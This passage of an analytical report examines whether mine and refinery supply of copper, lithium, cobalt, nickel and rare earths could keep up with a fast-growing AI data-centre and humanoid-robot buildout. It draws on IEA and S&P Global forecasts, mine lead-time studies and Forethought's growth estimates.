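| Japan's mud | 145 tonnes of dysprosium | 5% of sales | Early 2030s |

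The copper figures can't be added together, because a 10% gain at existing mines could include some of the copper from leaching and tailings. If data centres got all 2.3 million tonnes, construction could rise from 30 to about 88 gigawatts a year, or one and a half doublings. If construction doubled every three years, it would reach that level around mid-2031, when many of the improvements could be in place. If it doubled every year, it would reach that level by mid-2028, when few of the plants would be running.

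## What forecasts of metal for the energy transition got right and wrong

Electric cars are the closest recent example of a product that multiplied quickly and needed metals mined only in small amounts. Sales, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 3 million in 2020 to 21 million in 2025, doubling roughly every 21 months. That pace is between the buildout's fast doubling time of one year and its slow one of three years. In 2021 forecasters warned that mines might not keep up. Lithium, nickel and cobalt mines then expanded so fast that prices slumped, while copper mines increased output by only about 2% a year.

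### From cars to tonnes of metal

Forecasters multiply the number of units they expect companies to build by the amount of metal in each one. If carmakers sell 20 million electric cars with 50-kilowatt-hour batteries, and each kilowatt-hour needs 0.13 kilograms of lithium, the cars need 130,000 tonnes. The IEA makes similar calculations for solar panels, wind turbines and power lines, and adds an estimate for all other uses. It does this for several scenarios, one based on today's policies and others in which governments meet climate goals.

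A forecast can be right about car sales and still be badly wrong about demand for a metal. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt, had less than 10% of the electric-car market in 2020 and nearly half by 2024. A forecaster who predicted 2024 electric-car sales exactly, but expected 90% of the batteries to contain cobalt, would have overestimated the cobalt needed for those cars by about 80%.

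The IEA's *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2022, first published in 2021) allowed for such changes with 11 alternative cases. Projected cobalt demand in 2040 ranged from 6 to 30 times its level at the time, depending on battery chemistry and climate policy. That range was too wide to be much help to a company deciding whether to open a cobalt mine.

Forecasts of large multiples also attracted attention, as in Carbon Brief's *Mineral supplies for electric cars ‘must increase 30-fold’ to meet climate goals*. The multiples were large partly because they started from a low base. In 2021 the IEA expected clean-energy uses of lithium to grow 42-fold between 2020 and 2040 if governments met the Paris climate goals. Those uses took perhaps 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes in 2020, so the forecast implied roughly 0.8 to 1.1 million tonnes in 2040. In 2025 the IEA projected 809,000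 tonnes for 2040 under existing policies alone, so the alarming 2021 forecast now looks moderate, if anything.

### Why a list of announced mines runs short

Analysts estimate future supply by adding up the expected output of existing and planned mines. The base case in the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025* counts mines that are operating or under construction, plus projects likely to go ahead because they have permits, finance or customers. A second case adds fairly advanced projects that are still seeking money or permits. Neither case includes very early projects or mines not yet proposed.

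This method produces a gap in later years even when the industry is keeping up. Suppose demand for a metal grows by 3% a year and output from existing mines falls by 3% a year as their ore gets poorer. Suppose also that companies have announced exactly enough new mines to balance the market in five years, and none that would open after that.

| | Now | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
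| Demand | 100 | 116 | 134 | 156 |
| Output of existing mines | 100 | 86 | 74 | 63 |
| Output of announced mines | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Gap, as a share of demand | 0% | 0% | 23% | 40% |

The gap in the last two columns partly reflects how far ahead companies announce their plans. It is more worrying for a metal whose mines take over ten years to open, because a mine that will help in ten years should already be on the list. Copper fits that description much better than lithium does.

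In 2021 the IEA estimated that existing mines and projects under construction would meet half of the lithium and cobalt and 80% of the copper that the world would need in 2030 to stay on course for its climate goals. The IEA now expects the world to use 455,000 tonnes of lithium in 2030 under existing policies, and mines already produced more than half of that in 2025, about 290,000 tonnes. The two scenarios differ, but mines that the 2021 estimate left out must have supplied a good deal of the metal. By 2023 the IEA's *Demand for critical minerals for clean energy technologies is set to increase* reported that newly announced projects showed supply catching up.

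A forecast gap between supply and demand never appears in later statistics, because buyers can't use more metal than is available. Prices rise until producers supply more or buyers find an alternative. The warning itself may encourage both, so the absence of a shortage doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong to worry.

### Two lithium booms in a decade

The table compares the IEA's expectations in 2021 with later prices and growth in mine output. The nickel prices are annual averages on the London Metal Exchange.

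| Metal | Expectation in 2021 | Growth in mine output, 2015–2019 | Growth in mine output, 2021–2024 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | Plentiful ore at first, then too few mines | 27% a year | 34% a year | Up eightfold in 2021–22, then down over 80% |
| Nickel | Enough overall, but little of battery grade | 3.5% a year | 11% a year | About $26,000 a tonne in 2022, $17,000 in 2024 |
| Cobalt | Too few mines by 2030 if climate policy is strong | 4% a year | 15% a year | Fell from 2022 to early 2025, then rose about 130% |
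| Copper | Few new mines in the late 2020s | 1.9% a year (2015–2024) | 1.9% a year (2015–2024) | Record highs in 2026 |

Clean-energy uses of lithium, mainly car batteries, rose from 38,000 tonnes in 2021 to 128,000 in 2024, doubling every 21 months, the same pace as electric car sales. Other buyers also increased their use, from 57,000 to 77,000 tonnes, so battery makers didn't have to take this lithium from them. Nearly all of it came from new and expanded mines.

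But the extra supply arrived late. High prices between 2015 and 2017 had led to a surge of mining in Australia, then a glut and several years of low prices. Owners closed some mines, including Wodgina in Western Australia, which was shut from 2019 to 2022. The IEA's *Reliable supply of minerals*, a chapter of the 2021 report, therefore expected a near-term surplus of raw lithium, but warned that few companies could make high-purity lithium chemicals or afford to expand. Lithium prices then rose eightfold within two years.

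Electric car sales kept growing even when lithium prices peaked. They rose by more than 50% in 2022, from 6.6 million to 10.2 million, although the research firm BloombergNEF recorded a 7% rise in average battery prices. The IEA calculates that a fivefold rise in the price of lithium would make battery packs only about 20% more expensive. Higher copper prices would affect data-centre owners even less, because copper is such a small part of their costs.

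By early 2025 lithium cost at most 1.6 times as much as it had at the start of 2021. The IEA reports that the price more than doubled between January 2025 and April 2026 as companies bought more batteries to store electricity. Lithium producers had cut their investment during the price slump, so they may again be late with new supply.

### Indonesian nickel

The IEA's main concern about nickel in 2021 was purity. Batteries need high-purity metal or chemicals, but most new ore would come from Indonesia and the Philippines, whose ore was better suited to making stainless steel. Plants could extract battery-grade nickel from this ore with hot acid under pressure, but earlier plants of this kind had run late and over budget. Another option was to convert nickel pig iron, a cheap material for stainless steel, into a form that refineries could purify. The IEA thought this would be expensive and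 use a lot of energy.

Chinese companies built both kinds of plant in Indonesia. The Indonesian government had banned exports of nickel ore in January 2020 to force companies to process it there, and Chinese investors had already spent or committed about $30 billion. Between 2020 and 2024 Indonesia's share of the world's refined nickel rose from 30% to 43%, and the country supplied about 90% of the growth. Mines produced about 37% more nickel in 2024 than in 2021. At the growth rate of the late 2010s, the increase would have been 11%.

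Indonesia's expansion is probably the best precedent for an AI-driven buildout. Builders with enough money and a supportive host government made an unpopular technology work at scale within a few years. But the ore was already known and lay near the surface, and the country accepted the coal plants, pollution and forest clearance that came with the expansion.

### Batteries without cobalt

Carmakers were already replacing cobalt with nickel in 2021, and the IEA expected this to continue. It still projected that clean-energy demand for cobalt would grow sevenfold by 2040 under existing policies and more than twentyfold under the climate scenario. It also expected lithium hydroxide to displace lithium carbonate, because hydroxide is better for nickel-rich batteries. The rise of lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries undermined both forecasts, since they contain no cobalt and their makers mainly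 use carbonate.

If 450 gigawatt-hours of the car batteries sold each year are LFP, and each kilowatt-hour would otherwise have needed 0.1 kilograms of cobalt, carmakers avoid using 45,000 tonnes of cobalt a year, about 16% of what the world mined in 2024. The IEA (2024) expected total cobalt demand to only double by 2040, even if the world reached net-zero emissions by 2050. This forecast includes all uses of cobalt, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier multiples, but the change is still large.

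Cobalt supply kept growing anyway, because about 90% of cobalt is a byproduct of nickel or copper mining. New mines for those metals produced more cobalt regardless of demand for it. Prices fell until the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later imposed a quota.

LFP batteries have created other risks. China makes 75% of the purified phosphoric acid used to make them, and the IEA expects demand for the acid to exceed the output of existing and planned plants from around 2030.

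### Copper forecasts

The copper forecasts of 2021 were also imperfect. The IEA expected output at Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, to fall by at least 5% by 2025. But its operator, BHP, reported about 1.3 million tonnes for the year to June 2025, roughly 10% more than five years earlier. In April 2021, Goldman Sachs predicted that copper would reach $15,000 a tonne by 2025. The average price in 2025 was below $10,000, although the record price set in September 2026 came within 1% of the bank's figure.

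The broader forecast that supply would grow slowly was right. Copper mines added about 440,000 tonnes a year at their average growth rate, enough for 11 gigawatts of data centres. The IEA attributes the slow growth of copper and other base metals to poorer ore, higher costs and long lead times. Owners often prefer buying an existing mine to building one.

### How the gaps for 2035 have changed

In its 2025 edition, the IEA projected that mines would supply 30% less copper and 40% less lithium than the world would need in 2035. An IEA analyst said the copper gap could reach 40% under ambitious climate policies, according to The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035*. The 2026 edition lowers the projected copper gap to 25%, mainly because of new projects in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia.

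The Deep Dive gives the IEA's forecast of refined copper demand in 2035 as 33 million tonnes. If recycling supplied 6 million of that, a gap of 25% in the remainder would be nearly 7 million tonnes a year, the amount of copper in 170 gigawatts of data centres. A faster buildout would widen this gap. The estimated gap shrank by five percentage points in a single year, or about 1.4 million tonnes, enough for 34 gigawatts, and the estimate could easily change by as much again.

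The lithium gap has also narrowed. The 2026 edition forecasts that demand will a little more than triple by 2040, compared with a fivefold rise in the previous edition. Most of that apparent cut comes from a higher starting point. Recent growth rates suggest the world used about 250,000 tonnes in 2025, and the previous edition's forecast of 928,000 tonnes for 2040 is 3.7 times that amount.

For cobalt, by contrast, the IEA raised its projected 2035 supply gap from just over 15% to more than 25%, even though it lowered its demand forecast. The gap grew because of Congo's export quota, which the government could lift far more quickly than a company could open a mine.

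Trade restrictions can also leave countries short of a metal when total world supply looks sufficient. For its 2025 edition, the IEA recalculated the 2035 balances without the supply and demand of each metal's largest supplier. The rest of the world could then meet only 35 to 40% of its needs for magnet rare earths, even though world supply looked sufficient. It could meet 65% of its needs for lithium and cobalt, and almost 100% for copper. By 2035, existing and planned plants outside China could turn only about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths a year into metals, alloys and magnets. That would be enough for about 18 million average humanoid robots if carmakers and wind-turbine makers bought none.

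### Is there enough metal in the ground?

Simon Michaux of the Geological Survey of Finland argues that the world doesn't have enough metal to replace fossil fuels. In work published since 2021, he calculated that one generation of wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles would need about 4.5 billion tonnes of copper. That is more than four times today's reserves and almost 200 years of mining at the 2025 rate.

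Much of the dispute concerns storage. Michaux assumed that batteries would hold about four weeks of wind and solar output, because winter weather can reduce both for long periods. The table shows how much this assumption affects lithium demand if the world consumes roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and batteries need 0.13 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour of capacity.

| Use of lithium | Lithium needed | Years of 2025 mine output |
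|---|---|---|
| Six hours of world electricity | 2.7 million tonnes | 9 |
| Four weeks of world electricity | 300 million tonnes | 1,030 |
| 1.4 billion cars with 60 kWh batteries | 11 million tonnes | 38 |

The US Geological Survey put lithium reserves at about 30 million tonnes in early 2025 and resources at 115 million. The known resources are therefore too small for four weeks of storage in lithium batteries, while six hours of storage and a world fleet of electric cars would use less than half of the reserves. Critics reply that nobody would build four weeks of lithium batteries. Grids could get through long periods of bad weather more cheaply with hydropower, nuclear power, long-distance lines or stored fuels.

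Seaver Wang, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Joule* the materials needed for power plants under 75 climate and energy scenarios up to 2050. They found that reserves were sufficient, although production of some materials, including neodymium, dysprosium and tellurium, would have to grow considerably. They left out batteries, vehicles and power lines, which account for most of the lithium and much of the copper, so their result doesn't directly refute Michaux.

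Reserves also grow as companies explore. The IEA notes that lithium reserves rose by 40% between 2011 and 2019, while annual production almost tripled. Copper reserves grew by 30% in ten years despite continued mining. Michaux's copper total is slightly less than the US Geological Survey's estimate of 5 billion tonnes of identified and undiscovered copper resources. The critics have the better case on total resources, but Michaux is right that current mines are far too small for a rapid transition.

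Total copper reserves would matter to the buildout only at an extreme scale. If mines supplied the copper for 1,000 gigawatts of data centres a year on top of their current output, today's reserves would last about 16 years.

### Lithium's growth rate and copper's

Mining companies had years of notice that demand for battery metals would rise, because governments announced subsidies and dates for ending petrol-car sales, and carmakers published their production plans. They would have far less warning if the AI buildout suddenly accelerated, since developers can build a data centre in two years or less. Lithium producers that have been through two price collapses might also refuse to expand without long-term contracts.

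Copper production is already much larger, so a given percentage increase is harder to achieve. The next table shows how fast mine output would have to grow if mines supplied all the extra copper for data centres and other buyers' use stayed constant. In the table, data-centre construction starts at 30 gigawatts a year.

| Doubling time | Years from now | Data centres built per year | Extra copper per year | Mine growth needed |
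|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 3 | 60 GW | 1.2 million tonnes | 1.7% a year |
| One year | 3 | 240 GW | 8.4 million tonnes | 11% a year |
| One year | 5 | 960 GW | 37 million tonnes | 21% a year |

The usual growth in copper mine output would cover the first three years of the slower buildout if other buyers used no more copper than they do today. For the faster buildout, copper mine output would have to grow for three years as fast as nickel output did during its boom, and then even faster. Lithium mine output has grown by more than 21% a year, but it rose by little more than 100,000 tonnes in total between 2021 and 2024.

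Money would probably not be the main obstacle. The underground copper mine that London South East described would cost about $14,400 per tonne of annual output. At that rate, mines producing an extra 8.4 million tonnes a year would cost about $120 billion, roughly a quarter of NVIDIA's current annual revenue. New mines may well cost twice as much today. Companies would also have to build the equivalent of almost 190 mines the size of the one London South East described within three years.

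## Whether new mines and refineries would arrive in time

Mines take an average of 16 years to go from discovery to first production, based on 232 mines and projects in S&P Global's database (Manalo 2026, *From Discovery to Delay*). The 203 mines that have opened took 14 years on average, while the 29 that haven't are on course to take nearly 30.

A buildout that doubled every year would grow about 16,000-fold in 14 years, so new mines that took that long to open would be irrelevant to it. But companies have already found many deposits, and have drilled and studied some of them for decades. For those deposits, much of the 16 years has already passed.

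The averages also depend on which mines the analysts include. A project stuck since the 1990s counts among the 29 unopened projects, while a similar deposit that opened quickly counts among the opened mines, so the unopened group's average is longer partly because of selection. The opening dates for the unopened projects are estimates. Manalo says that their lead time is five times that of mines opened in the 1990s, but the study counts only deposits found since 1990, so a mine in the sample that opened in the 1990s can't have taken more than about nine years.

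Lead times seem to have lengthened. In an earlier S&P Global comparison, which includes deposits found in the 1980s, mines that opened between 2005 and 2009 took an average of 12.7 years, and those that opened between 2020 and 2023 took 17.9. S&P Global attributes the increase to longer exploration, studies and permitting, and to longer waits for finance and construction permits. Its averages for copper alone range from 16 to 24 years, and the highest includes many projects that haven't opened.

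### The years that remain for a known deposit

Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, divide the lead time of 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023 into stages.

| Average years | Copper | Nickel | All 127 mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 12.4 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| From finished studies to the decision to build | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Construction | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
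| Total | 16.2 | 17.5 | 15.7 |

After finishing a feasibility study, which works out how to build a mine and whether it would be profitable, a company typically needs another 3.8 years to produce copper. After deciding to build, it needs about 2.4 years. The National Mining Association, an American industry body, supported the analysis behind these figures, which argues that American permitting is too slow. The short construction times are more credible because they don't obviously help that argument.

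A country's average lead time from discovery is a poor guide to its future supply. Bonakdarpour and colleagues put Zambia's at 34 years, the longest of any country. Yet Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo together add almost 650,000 tonnes to the IEA's latest forecast of copper supply in 2035, according to Mining.com's *Acid test*.

S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) lists 263 major copper deposits found between 1990 and 2025, of which 165 have yet to produce anything. The 263 deposits contain 1.4 billion tonnes of copper, an average of 5.3 million each. If companies recovered 85% of that over 30 years, an average deposit would yield about 150,000 tonnes a year. The table applies this estimate to the deposits that aren't yet producing.

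| Stage | Deposits | Possible copper output per year | Typical remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| In construction or preparing for production | 17 | 2.6 million tonnes | Up to 2.4 years |
| Studies finished | 13 | 2 million tonnes | About 4 years |
| Studies unfinished | 135 | 20 million tonnes | 4 to 16 years |

The output figures are rough and probably too high, because some of this copper will never be worth mining. They still suggest that companies have found enough copper to double world mine output. But the companies lack finished studies, and only about a tenth of the deposits are close to opening.

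### Expansions, restarts and fast approvals

Expanding a working mine avoids many of the early stages of developing a new one. In its copper study, S&P Global expects 48% of new copper supply to come from expansions and the rest from new mines. Companies now spend 43% of their copper exploration budgets at existing mine sites and 25% searching for entirely new deposits. Focusing on existing sites brings copper to market sooner but leaves fewer new deposits for the 2040s.

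Owners can also reopen closed mines. Viscaria, in northern Sweden, operated from 1983 to 1997. A third of the new site was complete in early 2026, and its owner expects the first concentrate by 2028, according to S&P Global's *Viscaria to ramp up Sweden's mined copper output by a third* (2026).

S&P Global reports that the fastest of the 127 mines took six years from discovery and the slowest took 32. Laos has the shortest national average, at roughly 10 years, according to the International Copper Association Australia. The Eagle nickel and copper mine in Michigan took 12 years from discovery to production, even though it received its main permit just over a year after its owner finished the feasibility study.

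Some of the slowest mines to open were delayed by a lack of money. The feasibility study for Bystrinskoye, a Russian copper mine, was finished in 2011, but the mine didn't open until 2018 because its backers had trouble securing funds. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines opened 12 years after its studies were complete, partly for the same reason. AI companies with large revenues could prevent such delays by financing mines themselves.

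New mines may take years to open even with ample funding and government support. Argentina now guarantees large investors stable taxes for 30 years, and companies are developing copper projects there with a combined capacity of 1.3 million tonnes a year. In Fastmarkets' *Argentina's Mendoza province open to mining*, the analyst Andy Cole says he expects no production until 2030 and thinks it would be lucky to reach 500,000 tonnes a year by 2034 or 2035.

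### Permits and public consent

Law and politics determine how long some stages take, however quickly engineers work. The US government estimates that an environmental impact statement takes about four years. S&P Global puts the whole American permitting process at seven to ten years, compared with about two in Australia and Canada. Permits can't explain all of the delay, though, because Canada's average lead time from discovery is 27 years when projects that haven't opened are included. Langford cites a review by the consultancy ERM in which permitting contributed to delays in 45% of mining cases.

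Companies can sometimes choose a site that needs fewer approvals. Ivanhoe Electric avoided federal land-use approvals for its Santa Cruz copper mine in Arizona by buying 6,205 acres of private farmland, according to Metals Wire's *Private land Santa Cruz mine poised to kick start a new era*. Webb's *Ivanhoe Electric pencils in 2026 construction start at Arizona copper mine* (2025) reports a planned output of 72,000 tonnes a year, enough for 1.8 gigawatts of data centres. Florence Copper, also in Arizona, began production in March 2026 after 18 years of development. The trade magazine Skillings calls it the first major new American copper mine since 2008.

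Governments can shorten reviews by changing the law. A 2023 American law lets some existing mines add capacity without a new federal review and allows companies to draft their own impact statements for agencies to check. AI systems could probably draft and check these documents far faster than people do. But agencies also need observations of water and wildlife through the seasons, which would still take a year to collect.

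Public consent is less predictable, and a government or court can block a project that has already been approved. Ecuador revoked the environmental licence of the Loma Larga gold project in October 2025, four months after granting it, because local people feared for their water supply. Panama's Supreme Court ruled against the contract for the Cobre Panamá copper mine in 2023, and the mine closed. Its owner had invested about $11 billion and mined there for four years. Opening many mines at once would probably provoke more such disputes, which could close existing mines as well as delay new ones.

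Some disputes over new mines are about who profits. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) describes Wafi-Golpu, a copper and gold deposit found in Papua New Guinea in 1990. The government wants at least 55% of the economic benefits to stay in the country, and it also disagrees with provincial leaders about dumping waste in the deep sea. Urgent demand for copper could lead to better terms, which might settle the argument over money but not the one over waste.

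### Resolution

Explorers found the Resolution deposit in Arizona in 1995. It contains about 18 million tonnes of copper, but it lies 1.5 to 2.1 kilometres underground, partly beneath Oak Flat, a place sacred to the San Carlos Apache. The companies developing the mine needed about 2,400 acres of federal land there, and a federal appeals court blocked its transfer while opponents sued.

The court allowed the transfer on 13 March 2026, and the owners, Rio Tinto and BHP, completed it three days later. On 29 September the court refused to reconsider, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *US appeals court declines to revisit Oak Flat land transfer*. Federal agencies have finished their main environmental review, but Arizona still has to approve the mine's plans for water, air pollution and waste.

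Even with the land secured, the owners don't expect to open the mine until the mid-2030s, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Rio Tinto injects $144M into Resolution Copper after land battle win*. Drillers are only now reaching parts of the deposit that were off limits. Resolution Copper (2026), the owners' joint venture, has awarded drilling contracts that last two and a half years. Other contractors will convert two shafts, each about 2.1 kilometres deep, and dig tunnels and a workshop near the bottom. On 5 November, Rio Tinto (2026) announced another $144 million for feasibility studies, engineering and equipment. The owners have not yet decided whether to build the full mine.

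If Resolution opens in 2035, it will have taken 40 years from discovery, but only nine of those years remain. More drilling rigs and robots that dug tunnels around the clock could shorten that time. But the two deep access shafts would limit how much equipment could work underground at once, and the owners would still need drilling results before they designed the mine.

Resolution is one of the world's largest undeveloped copper deposits, and Rio Tinto says it could supply up to a quarter of American copper demand. By the earlier estimate, American manufacturers buy around 2 million tonnes a year, so the mine could supply up to 500,000 tonnes a year, enough for 12.5 gigawatts of data centres. That is less than half of the 30 gigawatts that builders now add each year.

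### Refineries for rare earths and copper

New rare-earth mines won't help magnet makers outside China unless new refineries also open outside China. Alden calculates that mines outside China and Myanmar produce about 16,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) a year, roughly twice the 7,800 tonnes that refineries outside China produce. Refining the other 8,200 tonnes would supply enough NdPr for almost 9 million average humanoid robots a year, or about 7.6 million if the figures are for oxide rather than metal.

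Current plans won't close this gap. The IEA expects announced rare-earth mines outside the leading producer to reach nearly 50,000 tonnes of annual capacity by 2035, but planned refining capacity is under 40,000 tonnes. Plants that make metal and magnets would still be able to process only the 18,000 tonnes mentioned earlier.

A refinery should take less time than a mine because there is no deposit to find, and extending a working refinery can be quick. Lynas, an Australian company that refines rare earths in Malaysia, announced plans in 2024 to separate dysprosium there and produced its first dysprosium oxide in May 2025. New sites take longer. In 2019 Lynas chose Kalgoorlie, in Western Australia, as the site for a plant that opened in late 2024, even though the plant handles only the first steps of refining.

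Refineries outside the dominant country also cost more and take longer because they lack an industry around them. For example, the IEA says only a handful of companies make key machines for processing graphite, so a builder elsewhere may have to wait for a foreign supplier or develop its own. Rare-earth refiners also compete with copper producers for scarce sulphuric acid.

Copper has the opposite problem, because mines don't produce enough concentrate to keep smelters full. In 2024 the world's smelters could have processed about 1.5 million tonnes more copper than mines sent them, according to S&P Global. Existing smelters could therefore handle the copper for another 38 gigawatts of data centres a year. Smelters now compete so hard for concentrate that some pay mines for the chance to process it, when normally the mine pays the smelter. A new smelter in a Western country would cost $1 billion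 to $4 billion, and few investors would build one on those terms.

### How long existing supply would last

To compare these lead times with the growth of the buildout, we can rewrite the earlier formula for headroom in tonnes:

years = doubling time × log₂(headroom × world supply / present use by the buildout)

Suppose the buildout can take 10% of each metal's supply without new mines. For copper, that is 2.8 million of 28 million tonnes. Data centres already use 1.1 million tonnes, so their demand can grow about 2.5-fold, or 1.3 doublings.

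Robots start from a much smaller base. At 0.92 kilograms of NdPr each, 100,000 robots a year use 92 tonnes. Robot production would have to grow 95-fold, or double about 6.6 times, to use a tenth of the world's 87,000 tonnes. At 6 kilograms of copper each, the same robots use only 600 tonnes, so production would have to double about 12 times to use 2.8 million tonnes.

| Years until the buildout uses 10% of world supply | Doublings | Doubling every year | Every two years | Every four years |
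|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper for data centres | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| NdPr for robots | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13 | 26 |
| Copper for robots | 12.2 | 12 | 24 | 49 |

Doubling the headroom to 20% allows only one more doubling of demand in each row. The headroom for data-centre copper would then last 2.3 years at the fastest growth rate and 9.4 years at the slowest. At 40%, which would require severe cuts by other buyers, it would last 3.3 years at the fastest rate, still less time than a deposit usually takes to start producing after its studies are complete.

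With a one-year doubling time, data centres would reach the 10% limit before the average copper mine could be built, even if construction started immediately. With a two-year doubling time, only mines about to start construction would open in time. With a four-year doubling time, builders would have 5.4 years, enough to open a mine at a typical deposit that already has a finished study.

Robot makers have longer to find NdPr. If their output doubled every year, they could use mines that are now partway through their studies. If it doubled every two years, they would have 13 years, which is nearly enough time to discover and open a new mine. The copper in robots is a more distant concern, because data centres would have used up the spare copper long before.

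These figures depend on a few assumptions. If factories built only 50,000 robots this year, the low end of estimates for 2026, robots would need one more doubling to reach each limit. If supply grows by a fraction *g* each year and the buildout can still take only the same share of it, the formula becomes

years = log₂(headroom × world supply / present use) / (1/doubling time − log₂(1 + *g*))

If NdPr supply grew by 6% a year, it would last 7, 16 or 40 years at the three doubling times, compared with 6.6, 13 and 26 if supply stayed flat. Growth in existing supply therefore matters much more to a slow buildout than to a fast one.

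Robot makers cut off from China would have much less time. If all 100,000 robots had to rely on the 7,800 tonnes of NdPr refined outside China, their use would grow from the present 92 tonnes to a tenth of that supply in only 3.1 doublings. Building enough refineries for all 16,000 tonnes mined outside China would allow one more doubling before their use reached that share.

### Could robots double every year?

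Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year once AI systems can direct them as well as skilled people direct their own bodies. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the analysis a rough research note. The estimate comes from two methods, both of which assume today's machines and plentiful AI labour.

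One method is to estimate how quickly factories could produce their own replacements. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. If all that output were new factories and robots, the total stock of buildings and machines would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI systems could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

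The other method, to which Forethought gives less weight, estimates how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and got twice as much done per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a growing robot industry also has to build factories, and building them quickly is expensive, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to one or two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year because AI would replace much of the human engineering included in the robot's cost.

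Forethought's more cautious estimate for the real world is a doubling time of a few years at first. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. These doubling times are close enough to the table's middle column that NdPr might last for over a decade.

Forethought ignores resource limits for simplicity. Both of its methods use dollar values, so they assume a factory can buy as much copper or NdPr as it can pay for at roughly today's prices. That assumption works for one factory, but all factories together can't buy more NdPr than refineries produce. Metal accounts for so little of a robot's cost that a severe shortage might barely change Forethought's calculation until manufacturers couldn't get magnets at all.

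Forethought also expects growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. If the price of robots halves after every three doublings, as its figures for the whole economy suggest, each set of three doublings would take half as long as the one before. Starting from one year per doubling, robots would reach the 10% limit for NdPr after 4.6 years instead of 6.6. They would reach the limit for copper only a year after that, instead of almost six years, which would leave builders little time to solve one shortage before the next began.

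### S&P Global's forecast for copper mines

S&P Global takes the opposite view and argues that a copper shortage could constrain AI by slowing the growth of electricity supply. It projects that mine output will rise from 23 million tonnes in 2025 to a peak of 27 million in 2030, then fall to 22 million by 2040 as ore gets poorer and old mines run out. Even with more recycling, this leaves the gap of about 10 million tonnes described earlier.

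S&P Global describes its mine forecast inconsistently. According to the text, output will fall to 22 million tonnes if nobody develops new mines or expands old ones. According to notes under the charts, the figures already include planned projects, weighted by how likely they are to open: 90 to 100% for those with firm commitments, 65% for probable ones and 40% for possible ones. The notes are more likely to be right, because S&P Global says elsewhere that the gap remains after counting planned projects. If so, opening the mines that S&P Global expects won't be enough to close the gap. Companies would also have to rescue projects that would otherwise fail or start new ones.

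To close the copper gap of 10 million tonnes, mines would have to produce 32 million tonnes in 2040. Output would need to grow by 2.2% a year from 2025, slightly faster than its recent rate of 1.9%. Replacing the copper lost as old mines decline would be harder, but the industry already does a good deal of this.

Mines are forecast to produce 4 million tonnes more copper in 2030 than in 2025, enough for another 100 gigawatts of data centres a year. If data centres got all of the increase, their annual copper use could rise from 1.1 to 5.1 million tonnes in five years, doubling about every 2.3 years. Other buyers could keep using as much copper as they do now, but no more.

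S&P Global and Forethought disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Forethought asks how fast machines could make more machines if they had the materials, while S&P Global asks how much copper mining companies will produce under near-normal conditions. Neither has modelled AI systems running the mines and studies as well as the factories. S&P Global's forecast also includes only slow growth in data centres' copper use, to 2.5 million tonnes in 2040. A buildout that doubled every year would pass that level in little more than a year.

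A copper shortage also wouldn't necessarily stop AI companies, since they could afford to outbid most other buyers. Utilities might find it harder to pay, which would slow data centres that depend on the public grid.

### Starting mines before the limit

An obvious reply to the table is that nobody would wait until supply ran short. Mining companies and governments can forecast demand, and AI companies could order mines years in advance. The calculation can be turned around to show how early they would have to commit. If a mine takes *L* years to open, someone has to start it when the buildout's share of supply is

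limit / 2^(*L* / doubling time)

| Share of supply at which work must start, for a limit of 10% | Doubling every year | Every two years | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit with finished studies (3.8 years) | 0.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Undiscovered deposit (16 years) | 0.0002% | 0.04% | 0.6% |

Data centres already use 3.9% of the world's copper. If the buildout doubles every one or two years, companies would therefore have needed to commit to new mines before now. If it doubles every four years, they still have about a year and a half to start building at deposits whose studies are complete.

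The reply is stronger for NdPr, because robots use only 0.1% of it today. If robot production doubled every year and new mines took 3.8 years, companies would have to start them when factories were making about 680,000 robots a year. Argus Media's market sources expect production to reach roughly that level around 2030. But robots would then use only 0.7% of the world's NdPr, too little to raise its price much, so companies would have to invest based on a forecast. Lithium producers who did that have twice suffered a price collapse.

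Mining companies aren't preparing for such growth. They spent $3.3 billion looking for copper in 2025, half as much as in 2012. Investment in critical minerals has fallen by 9%, according to Mining Digital's *IEA*, which covers the agency's 2026 outlook. S&P Global calculated that about 40% of new copper projects wouldn't be profitable at the 2025 price. More would be profitable at the higher prices of late 2026, but a company needs good prices for decades to recover the cost of a mine.

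AI companies could take on that risk by signing long contracts. At the earlier figure of about $14,400 per tonne of annual output, mines producing 2.8 million tonnes a year would cost $40 billion, or perhaps $80 billion at today's costs. That is 9 to 17% of NVIDIA's annual revenue. The mines would supply enough copper for data-centre use to double once beyond the 10% limit.

Preparing deposits without building mines would be cheaper and less risky. If someone finished the studies and obtained the permits for all 135 unstudied deposits, the remaining wait would fall to about four years, or less if robots sped up construction. Resolution's latest drilling and development programme costs about $500 million. At that price, preparing all 135 would cost roughly $68 billion, but most would probably cost less because few are as deep as Resolution. Owners could then wait to build until demand became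 clear, though permits can expire and governments can change their minds.

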